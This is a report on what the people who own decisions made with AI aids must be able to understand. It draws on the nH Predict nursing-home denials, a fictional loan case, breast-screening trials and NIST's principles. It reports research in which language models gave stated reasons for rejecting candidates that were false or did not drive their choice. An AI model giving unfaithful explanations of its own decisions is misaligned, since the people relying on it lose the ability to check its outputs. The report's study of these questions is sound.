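# Explainability requirements for AI decision aids: what the person who owns the decision must be able to understand

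## The person who owns the decision

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a recommendation, score or ranking to use in making a decision. Banks use them in lending, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and health insurers use them to predict how much care a patient will need. The person making the decision may accept or reject the output, and must answer for the result either way. Explainability requirements set out what that person must be able to learn about how the aid arrived at its output. The law sets some of these requirements, and the organisation using the aid sets others for itself.

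Most aids contain a model, a mathematical procedure that turns facts about a new case into an output. Developers have usually fitted the model to many past cases. Each fact, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, is called an input feature. A model is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the calculation between them, either because the maker keeps it secret or because it involves more numbers than a person could trace. A language model learns from a very large body of text to produce text, so it can also write reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences.

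People who work with any of these are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that the bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks.

### Aid or automated decision

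The same software can either help a person decide or make the decision itself, depending on what the people around it do. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", according to its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft as calling for a person with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. Many employers seem to fall short of this. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, they told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved.

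Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two causal roles a person can have in a decision. A person is a "gate" if no decision can be made without them, and a "switch" if the process runs by itself and they can only stop it or change the result. The screens might look much alike, but a user is a gate when the system waits for their approval and a switch when it acts unless they object within a short time. People who work with decision aids are usually gates, like a judge who receives a risk score and still has to pass sentence.

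Being a gate is not enough, however, because someone who must click "approve" on every case is still a gate even if they judge none of them. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared switch may protect people better than such a gate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that writers now use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without examining what the human does.

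### Authority, access and the duty to answer

What a person is able and obliged to do matters more than whether they are present. This report calls someone the decision owner if they have the authority to overrule the recommendation, access to the case itself, and a duty to answer for the result. If any of these is missing, they own the decision in name only, because they did not really make it or will never have to defend it.

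The person who owns the decision must be able to use their authority to overrule the aid. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system, because the stop button is broken or because the organisation ignores what the person does by default. They still count an option as real if it is merely unattractive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires that overruling not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures their throughput. The stricter test seems better for ownership, because an employee who can overrule the aid only by risking their job will probably do so only in the most glaring cases, and the aid will in effect decide all the others.

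Access means being able to examine the file, the patient or the applicant, with enough time to do so. The aid's summary is not enough, since it can contain only what went into the aid. Even with full access, a judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the evidence that fits it, which is why Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the output until the person has formed a view of the case. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further and argues that a system can shape the judgment by shifting attention, confidence and responsibility, while formal responsibility stays with the same person.

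The duty to answer is different because an organisation can assign it to anyone, including someone who had neither the power nor the knowledge to act otherwise. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of their situation and control over their own actions. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people see their own part in a similar way. In its experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less of a causal link to the crash, than participants who had one. This does not show that they oversee worse, but it does suggest that naming someone as accountable will not by itself make them act like an owner.

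The duty can also backfire if staff have to file a report whenever they overrule the aid but not when they agree with it, because agreeing then takes less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that organisations ask for documented reasons in both cases and check a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

### The Frances Walter denial

In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, the privately run alternative to the US public health insurance for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care, and naviHealth used a model called nH Predict. The model uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to match a patient with similar people in a database of six million, and estimates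 the length of stay. Its estimate for Walter was 16.6 days.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained records showing that two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days when asserting that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria for coverage. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying. According to medical notes from that month, Walter's pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

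The medical director had at least formal authority over that decision, but access is more doubtful. A director who had read the notes would have needed some reason besides the estimate to write that Walter had recovered, and one who had not read them was assessing the estimate rather than Walter. Neither company seems to have accepted the duty to answer for the decision. NaviHealth told STAT that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations. Security Health Plan cited privacy law and declined to discuss the case. Citing the estimate does not prove that it decided the matter, but naviHealth's account is hard to reconcile with a coverage assessment that rests on it.

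Ross and Herman's later reporting covers the period after UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020, so it is not evidence about Walter, but it shows how each condition can fail inside an organisation. In 2021 staff complained that a physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, and a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In 2022 the company set case managers a target of keeping patients' combined stays within 3% of the days the model projected, and in 2023 it tightened this to under 1%. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target. UnitedHealth disputes this account, saying that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's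 care.

The same dispute is now in court in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth, separate from Walter's case. The patients rely on the company's statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and allege that it used nH Predict instead. In her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions until later in the litigation. She also noted UnitedHealth's statement that thousands of employees are involved in issuing denials. With so many people taking part, it may be difficult to identify who owns any one denial. The case has not reached trial, and on 1 September 2026 the judge extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

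### What the owner, the affected person and the auditor need

An explanation that helps one of these people may be of little use to another. Walter's medical director needed it before the denial. Above all, the director needed to know that the 16.6 days were an estimate from the stays of similar patients, not the time Walter would need before she could look after herself. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay also depends on things like family support and the ability to pay. An owner who knows this can treat the figure as a reason to examine the patient and would not mistake it for a finding about her.

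The owner also needs to know what the aid left out. KFF Health News describes another nursing-home patient, whose nH Predict report and denial notice both omitted her surgical wound, which needed a new dressing every day, and her inability to climb stairs.

A person affected by someone else's decision reads the explanation afterwards and wants to know whether they can contest the decision, and on what grounds. Huberty (2023), a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, described the notices patients receive in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*. The first gives two days' warning and no reasons. The "Detailed Explanation" that follows contains at most a few sentences about the particular patient. Huberty said patients do not see the prediction, although naviHealth told STAT that it routinely shares the findings with them and their doctors.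 To appeal, patients have to collect hundreds of pages of medical records, and insurers that settle often admit they lacked those records when they issued the denial. A patient who knew from the start that the insurer lacked the records would have a strong ground for appeal without understanding anything about the model.

An auditor, meaning anyone who examines decisions from outside after the fact, usually needs many cases at once. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials when patients appealed, a pattern that no single medical director or patient could have seen. These denials were refusals of admission, unlike Walter's early cut-off. Across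 all the insurers in the review, patients and their providers appealed only 18% of denials, so the 97% figure does not show what share of all denials were wrong.

The other information an auditor needs depends on the question. The Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers meant it to achieve, what savings the company projected, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and how its internal review board oversaw the tool. The court did not order the company to produce the model's data, rules or source code, because it was not persuaded that these bear on a claim for breach of contract. An auditor checking whether the predictions are valid would need at least the data. Modelling experts told Ross and Herman that it is impossible to gauge the predictions' validity without knowing more about the patients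 in the database.

### A constructed loan case

The facts about nH Predict are disputed and its rules are secret, so a simpler case is useful for comparing explanations. This one, including its bank and applicant, is fictional.

A man applies for a loan. His debt ratio, the share of his income that goes to debt repayments, is 52%, and the bank's limit is 40%. His record also shows one missed payment. The bank's decision aid recommends refusal. The loan officer, who has to accept or reject this recommendation, knows that the bank's own payment system caused the missed payment. The aid's input features don't include this information.

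The aid might follow either of two rules. Under rule A, it refuses only if both the high debt ratio and the missed payment are present. Under rule B, it refuses if either is present.

| | Record as it stands | Record after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 52% (above the limit) | 52% (above the limit) |
| Missed payment | yes | no |
| Rule A | refuse | approve |
| Rule B | refuse | refuse |

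The two rules give the same answer on the current record, so the officer cannot tell from the recommendation which rule produced it. A note that the aid had considered the debt ratio and the missed payment would not help her, because it would be true under either rule.

Suppose the officer corrects the record. Under rule A, the aid now recommends approval. The missed payment was a pivotal condition, a fact about the case that would change the recommendation if it were different, and only the bank's mistake had kept the aid from recommending the loan. Under rule B, the aid still recommends refusal because the debt ratio of 52% is still above 40%. If she wants to lend, she has to overrule the aid on the debt ratio and defend that choice, and her knowledge of the payment system won't help her do so.

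She has the authority, she knows the case better than the aid's designers could, and she will have to answer for the result. But she can still go wrong if she doesn't know which rule the aid applied. She might assume that the correction settles the matter and tell the applicant to expect his money, which is a mistake under rule B. Or she might conclude from the 52% that the missed payment makes no difference and let the refusal stand, which is a mistake under rule A. If the bank lets her correct the record and rerun the aid before she decides, she can see what happens to this applicant. If the correction has to go through another department and takes three weeks, she must know the rule.

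The applicant needs to know that the missed payment is on his record so that he can dispute it. Under rule B, he also needs to know that disputing it will not get him the loan while his debt ratio is above the limit. An auditor would want to know how many other customers have a missed payment on record that the payment system caused, and which of them the bank refused because of it. The customers refused for that reason are those above the debt limit under rule A and those within the limit under rule B.

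## Whether the owner needs an explanation or only an accurate aid

The loan officer can go wrong because she doesn't know which rule the aid applied. Her manager might answer that she doesn't need to know. If the aid judges applicants better than she does, she can follow it, and more applicants will get the right decision. On this accuracy view, an owner may rely on an aid that nobody can explain, as long as there is good evidence that it is accurate.

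The main argument on the other side starts from responsibility. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner must answer for the decision.
2. Answering for a decision means giving the reasons on which she made it.
3. When she relies on a recommendation, the reasons behind it become part of hers.
4. So she needs access to those reasons.

### The argument from responsibility

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a person with no duty to answer isn't the owner. But a bank could choose to have no owner, so the premise still needs a defence. Philosophers who accept it argue first that someone who expects the blame for a careless refusal has a motive to be careful. They also argue that an applicant whom the bank has wronged, unlike the victim of a storm, should be able to demand an admission and an apology from somebody. The bank might point the applicant to the aid's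 developers or to the managers who bought it. They may deserve some blame, but so many people contribute to an aid that it is often hard to say who caused a particular mistake, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen it. Even if they built the best aid possible, it will still get some applicants wrong.

Defenders of the argument allow exceptions. If self-driving cars prove much safer than human drivers, and there is no time to hand control to a person before a crash, it may be right to accept that nobody is held responsible for some crashes. This exception would rarely cover loan refusals, because they are seldom that urgent.

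The next two premises rest on the same condition of sufficient knowledge that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. An officer who accepts the aid's recommendation knows that she is refusing a loan. But under rule A she is refusing it because of her own bank's mistake, while under rule B she would be refusing it for the man's debts alone. These are different things to do to someone, and her inability to tell which she is doing seems to excuse her. The demand for an explanation therefore falls on the bank, which has to let her find out the reasons for its refusals if it wants somebody who can answer for them.

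The argument is strongest when the owner disagrees with the aid's recommendation. Suppose the officer has good but inconclusive reasons to think the man will repay, but the aid predicts that he won't. The aid may have found a pattern that she missed, or it may be wrong. She cannot compare its reasons with hers, so on this argument it is arbitrary whether she follows it or overrules it. When she already agrees with the recommendation, it changes nothing, so an unexplained aid would be pointless.

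Both halves of this dilemma seem too strong. Agreement is some evidence that the judgment is right, because two judges who tend to make different mistakes are less likely to be wrong together. When they disagree, the owner has some basis for choosing between them if he or she knows how often each is right.

### Accuracy as a reason

That last point gives the accuracy view grounds to challenge the second premise. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sets out the view in detail before criticising it. He cites the ethicist Alex London, who argued in 2019 that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. London thinks that where doctors don't understand the causes of a disease, preferring an explainable aid to a more accurate one will leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for unnecessary tests.

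Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a computer-calculated chemotherapy dose if the calculation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They require that developers specified, coded and maintained the program by recognised methods, and that experts accept its output as an indicator of what it is meant to assess. An aid that estimated criminality from photographs of faces would fail this last condition even if it did well in a test.

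If they are right, an owner can meet the second premise without an explanation of the recommendation. "I followed the aid because it is right more often than I am" is a reason, and can be a very good one.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is probably the most striking current example. It starts from a patient's first complaint and chooses questions and tests until it settles on a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency-department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests it selected would also have cost between a third and half as much as those the physicians chose.

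If the physicians' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and the two never give the same wrong diagnosis, then when a physician and MAI-DxO disagree about one of the very hard cases, the system will be right about 76% of the time, the physician about 9%, and neither about 15%. The true figures will differ, because both probably struggle with some of the same cases. Even so, a physician would need an unusually good reason to prefer her own diagnosis, and following the system would not be arbitrary.

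The comparison is limited because it used simulated consultations and generalist physicians working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and the study did not include them. More importantly for an owner, no physician in the comparison used MAI-DxO, so the results only cover the system and the doctors deciding separately. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will interact with the system alongside their normal treatment.

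Citing the aid's accuracy is also a poor answer to the person affected, because it is the same answer for everyone. A patient who asks why the hospital refused her a treatment learns why it uses the aid, but not what about her case led to the refusal. Buijsman compares the accuracy view to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, on which a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But a convicted person can appeal, and needs to know the grounds for the conviction to do so well.

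An owner whose only reason for a decision is the aid's track record is also defending the choice to use the aid, which probably wasn't hers. The hospital or bank made that choice, and its managers would be better placed to answer for it. This may not matter much for a chemotherapy dose, since the patient mostly wants the right dose. It matters more for a refusal, because the refused person needs something to dispute.

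### What the radiologists saw

The accuracy view has better evidence where researchers tested an aid together with the people who used it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. The Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each set of images without AI, or screening with an AI system. The system sorted the images by risk, and in most cases a single radiologist then read them.

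*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, and standard screening found 73.8%. The remaining cancers were found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. An earlier analysis found that radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings. Unlike the MAI-DxO study, this one measured the final decisions of people who could reject the system's output.

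The radiologists did well, but they had more than an accurate score to work with. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Every examination came with a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologist could see from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious places in the image and gave each one its own score. The radiologist first read the images without these marks, then switched them on.

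The system's mark showed a radiologist where to look and how suspicious the system rated the spot, but not what made it suspicious, which she could often see for herself. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the mark circles a small mass with spiky edges, which turned out to be a 5-millimetre cancer. A radiologist who sees such a mass has her own reason to call the woman back and can give that reason to anyone who asks.

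The radiologists also often disagreed with the system. It flagged about 1.2% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall all these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, the radiologists recalled 189 women from this group, of whom 136 had cancer. The recall figures can't show whether the radiologists were right about the women they did not recall, since those women had no follow-up tests at that point. But specificity did not fall, and it probably would have if the radiologists had recalled everyone the system flagged.

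So the trial is good evidence that an owner can work well without the system's reasons when she can examine the same evidence herself. It is weaker evidence about aids like nH Predict, because a medical director can't look at a predicted stay of 16.6 days and see whether it is right.

### Whether the aid's reasons become hers

The circled mass also shows that the third premise can't be true of every owner who uses an aid. If the radiologist recalls a woman for more tests because of what she sees in the image, the system has directed her attention, much as a colleague might by pointing at the image and saying "look there." The system's reasons for circling the mass need not be among her reasons for the recall.

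The risk scores are harder to set aside. Lång and colleagues write that other screening programmes might hide the AI's output until a later meeting, to limit automation bias. They instead showed it earlier because they wanted to use the bias. They expected radiologists to take faint signs more seriously when they knew an examination was high risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low risk. If this worked as intended, some women came back for tests because of both a shadow in the image and a risk score of 10. The radiologist could describe the shadow, but she might have dismissed it if the score had been 3.

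To check whether an owner's own reasons were sufficient, we can ask whether she would have decided the same way without the recommendation, though she may not know. The loan officer could refuse the loan and justify the refusal by pointing to the man's debt ratio. A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be right or lawful, whether or not they produced it. But if she would have approved the loan had the aid recommended approval, and the aid was following rule A, then the man was refused because of the missed payment. Her answer about his debts would lead him to try to fix the wrong problem.

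Buijsman suggests avoiding the difficulty by changing what the aid does. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that proposes hypotheses and further tests without predicting whether the patient has the condition. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis using only the test results. He also describes a health insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without AI. An employee therefore makes every rejection and has their own reasons for it.

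The bank could copy the insurer. Its aid would approve the clear cases and pass the man's file to the officer with no recommendation. She would look at his debts, discount the missed payment and decide, without needing to know whether the aid used rule A or rule B. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because she might still guess that the aid had found something wrong with any file that reached her. This arrangement seems a good solution where an organisation is free to redesign the process. But adopting it means accepting much of the third premise, since it protects the owner's reasons by keeping the recommendation from her.

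### The double-standard objection

Another objection to the whole argument is that people's reasoning is opaque too. A loan officer can't inspect the activity in her own brain, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that moved her. Zerilli and colleagues raised this in 2019 as a question about double standards, and London makes a similar point about doctors. If a bank accepts an officer's imperfect account of her own judgment, it seems unfair to require a better account of a machine's output.

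The objection works against anyone who wants a complete account of the calculation inside a model. No one gives such an account of a human decision, and an owner could hardly use one. The argument from responsibility requires only that the owner know which facts the recommendation relied on and how heavily they counted. The officer would want to know roughly the same from a colleague who advised her to refuse the loan. A simplified answer would do in both cases, as long as it does not misdescribe what mattered.

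Buijsman replies that even if people explain themselves badly, others can judge the explanation and decide whether to agree. He also thinks that because giving and following reasons is hard work, people would probably not have kept doing it in important matters unless it improved their decisions. This is plausible but rather speculative, since people might also keep doing it because it makes decisions look respectable.

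One practical reason to expect more of a decision aid than of a loan officer is that the aid is much easier to check. A bank can rerun the aid with an applicant's missed payment removed and see whether the recommendation changes, and it can do this for ten thousand applicants overnight. It can't, however, make an officer forget a file and judge it afresh. This argument doesn't depend on human reasoning being transparent.

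### Whether explanations lead to better outcomes

The argument from responsibility relies on what owners owe to other people, but Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should usually want explanations, because people can still make inaccurate decisions with an accurate aid. Owners reject good recommendations and accept bad ones, and in one experiment he cites, recruiters did worse with a more accurate aid because they put in less effort.

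Buijsman's other reason is that explanations can help people deal with mistakes discovered later. An applicant who knows what data the bank used can correct a false record. But if he accepts the data and thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, for instance by giving one missed payment too much weight, he has to know what weight it had to argue his case. Developers similarly need to know what caused a mistake if they want to stop it from recurring. When Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the shape and colour, but the causes of most errors are harder to guess. Buijsman admits that expecting explanations to help developers may be partly wishful thinking, since those who know the cause of an error often can't do much except retrain the model.

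The weakest part of his case is the evidence that explanations improve the owner's decisions. He reports that the usual kinds have made little or no difference in experiments, and argues that they failed because they did not give people a real understanding of the aid. He may be right, and he cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong recommendations. But his claim risks becoming impossible to refute if he can dismiss every explanation that fails to help as not a proper one.

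Buijsman also grants that if an opaque aid still leads to better final decisions, there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. The Swedish trial seems to be such a case, but it compared AI support with no AI, and no group of radiologists also received the system's reasons. Radiologists given those reasons might have found more than 80.5% of the cancers, or they might have wasted time on explanations they did not need.

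His argument is therefore strongest for the many decision aids that nobody has tested in a trial of that kind. A high score for such an aid alone does not show whether people will make better decisions with it.

Some of the reasons he collects do not depend on outcomes. People who can't learn why they were refused find it harder to speak up for themselves or to plan how to qualify next time. These reasons concern the affected person more than the owner, but the owner often has to pass the explanation on.

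### When the owner doubts the aid

An accuracy figure describes a group of cases, but the owner is deciding only one. Whether the figure should settle her doubt depends on her reason for doubting.

Sometimes the owner disagrees with the aid only because she has a different impression of the same facts. A generalist who has the same test results as MAI-DxO and favours another diagnosis should probably give way, or call in a specialist if there is time. But the aid's record must come from similar cases. The hard cases used to test MAI-DxO came from a medical journal, and its record on them may be a poor guide to its record on ordinary patients. Lång and colleagues likewise caution that their trial took place at one centre with one AI system, and that its radiologists were mostly very experienced.

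The loan officer's doubt is different because she has information that the aid lacks. Suppose the aid gives the right recommendation for 950 of every 1,000 applicants, but is wrong about 16 of the 20 whose records show a missed payment that the bank caused. It is then 95% accurate overall and 20% accurate for people like this man. The officer knows that he is one of the 20, so the lower figure applies to him.

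She is unlikely to have that figure, since a bank that had identified the 20 customers would presumably have corrected their records. Knowing the rule would serve her as well as having the figure. A defender of the accuracy view can fairly reply that, for this applicant, correcting the record and running the aid again would work just as well.

Rerunning the aid only works when the owner's knowledge fits one of its input features. The model may have had no input for the surgical wound that was missing from the nursing-home patient's nH Predict report. If so, someone deciding on her care would have no input to correct. They would have to know that the estimate did not account for the wound, and then judge for themselves how much longer she needed to stay.

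## What makes a decision path intelligible

To find out that an estimate ignores a surgical wound, someone has to see how the aid got from the patient to the estimate. The inputs, assumptions and steps that lead from a case to a recommendation are its decision path. A bank or hospital that wants to show owners this path needs to know what would make it intelligible to them. A workable definition has six conditions:

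1. The path is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the recommendation.
2. The owner can check its inputs and steps against their sources.
3. It shows which values are assumptions and which data are missing.
4. It shows the pivotal conditions.
5. It uses terms the owner understands, and she can read it in the time she has.
6. It comes with a statement of the aid's limits.

### How the loan officer's screen can fail

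Suppose the aid follows rule A, which requires both a high debt ratio and a missed payment for a refusal, but the officer's screen reads "Refused: debt ratio of 52% exceeds the 40% limit." Both figures are right, but the message describes rule B, under which the debt ratio alone is enough, and an officer who believes it won't correct the missed payment. This unfaithful path is worse than no explanation, because an officer without one might have tried the correction.

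Suppose the screen does list the missed payment, but without a date or an account. This officer knows that the bank's payment system caused it, but a colleague who knew only that the system had failed on certain days would need the date and the account to work that out. The officer should also be able to see which repayments went into the 52%, in case the bank counted a loan the borrower has already paid off.

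A model's stated reasons can be wrong even about the text it was given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open language models choose between candidates described in short profiles, then name something missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact, an error anyone could have caught by reading the profile.

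An aid also has to handle missing facts. If the man's latest payslip is missing, the aid might calculate his debt ratio from last year's income. A 30% pay rise since then would bring the ratio down from 52% to 40%, which is within the limit, but an officer who sees only "52%" has no reason to ask about a rise. One solution is to label every value, as VERDICT does when it matches patients to clinical trials. It marks each value as observed in the patient's record, imputed under a policy for missing data, or unresolved. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which introduces the system, includes stated assumptions, pivotal conditions and a trace of the steps in its formal definition of accountability.

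The officer may know which facts the aid used without knowing which of them would change the result. If the screen attributes 60% of the refusal to the debt ratio and 40% to the missed payment, she still can't tell whether correcting the payment is enough for approval. Under rule A, changing either fact leads to approval. Under rule B, both would have to change, and the screen should show this.

A model's claim about what would change its choice may also be false. Rastogi tested such claims by adding a sentence with the fact a model had named as missing when it rejected a candidate, then asking it to choose again. With four candidates, three of the models chose the rejected candidate more often after this sentence than after an irrelevant one of similar length. The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the first three when they chose among six candidates.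 The stated reason seems to have mattered sometimes, but the decision owner could not count on it.

A screen that shows "DTI 0.52 > 0.40; DLQ30 = 1" may be enough for the analyst who built the aid, but not for a loan officer who has never learned the codes. The right length for an explanation depends on how urgent the decision is. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which rightly leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado. A loan officer can spend several minutes on a file, though probably not an hour.

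Finally, an officer who doesn't know that the aid has no input for why a payment was missed might assume it has already accounted for the bank's failure. She would then defer to the aid on the one point where she has information it lacks.

### Comparison with NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that are meant or required to be explainable. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (explanation). The intended audience should be able to understand those explanations (meaningful), and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when confidence in its output is high enough (knowledge limits).

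NIST's principle of explanation accuracy is much the same as faithfulness, and its principle that explanations be meaningful rules out one the owner can't understand. Its principle of explanation requires only that an explanation exist, whatever its quality. NIST is stricter on limits than the six conditions, which would let an aid make a recommendation with a warning attached. Under NIST's principle, a bird-identification system should decline to name a species when given a picture of an apple or a very blurred photograph of a bird. Declining is safer when the aid can detect the problem. The loan aid can't detect a payment that the bank lost, so the officer's screen has to show the warning every time.

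NIST has no separate principle for checkable sources, stated assumptions or pivotal conditions. Phillips and colleagues discuss explanations that show the smallest change that would alter a result, but only as one technique among several. They probably differ here because they had developers, regulators and customers in mind rather than someone like the loan officer, who has a particular decision to make.

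An explanation's accuracy can conflict with its meaningfulness to the audience. A neuroscientist may explain a finding in full to a colleague but give friends a much simpler version, which they understand better but which teaches them less about the finding. A bank must likewise choose between giving the officer a complete explanation and giving her one she can use.

### Why a complete record can be unintelligible

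*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. It suggests that showing the officer every input and calculation would not make the decision path intelligible, even though the record would be complete.

Explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only what happened. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". If someone opens a door because she is hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. A complete record of a decision doesn't identify which difference is relevant to a particular question, so the reader has to find it herself.

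The officer wants to know why the aid recommended refusal rather than approval. She may also be comparing the applicant with someone in particular, such as a woman with the same debt ratio whose loan the aid recommended last week. The sentence "He has a missed payment on record and she does not" is enough to explain the difference. The officer can also tell from it that the aid is not following rule B, which would have refused them both.

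Explanations are also selective. Most events have far more causes than anyone could list, and people pick out one or two. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from their legs, eyes, wings and stings. Mentioning the six legs is enough to explain why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, but a full account of why the picture shows a beetle would have to cover the other features too. Miller argues that complete explanations impose too great a mental burden, and that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not yet an explanation.

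He may overstate the case when he writes that people request only contrastive explanations. He reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions, typically asked out of curiosity, have no foil and call for the whole chain. An auditor may sometimes want the whole chain, but the officer seldom does, because she has to choose between accepting and rejecting.

Whoever selects what to show from a decision path also decides what the owner won't see. "Debt ratio of 52%," selected from the path under rule A, leaves out the fact she could have corrected. A short version should therefore always keep the pivotal conditions, and the full record should be available to anyone who doubts the summary.

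### Faithful and plausible explanations

The content of an explanation can also be chosen because it is convincing. An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. They describe a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

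The judge could not detect the problem by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who understood the model well enough to recognise an unfaithful explanation would not have needed an explanation, so a reader's opinion measures only plausibility. They also show that better decisions don't prove faithfulness, by imagining a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the wrong answers would look odd, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

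Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim to be plausible. Miller suggests that if the goal is to gain trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats aiming for plausibility as an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation is convincing even when the model is wrong. The second view seems right for decision owners, because the officer is there partly to catch the aid's mistakes, and an explanation designed to win her agreement makes that harder.

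An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful to the model. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to misdescribe the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. For the officer, the most important related input is the same file without the missed payment. "Refused because of the debt ratio and the missed payment together; neither would be enough alone" lets her predict that the model would approve that file, without showing her any of the arithmetic.

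### Explanation and justification

Even a faithful explanation of a credit refusal may be the wrong thing to give the applicant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the applicant needs a justification, and that the law should be read as requiring one. The paper uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons they can offer for it.

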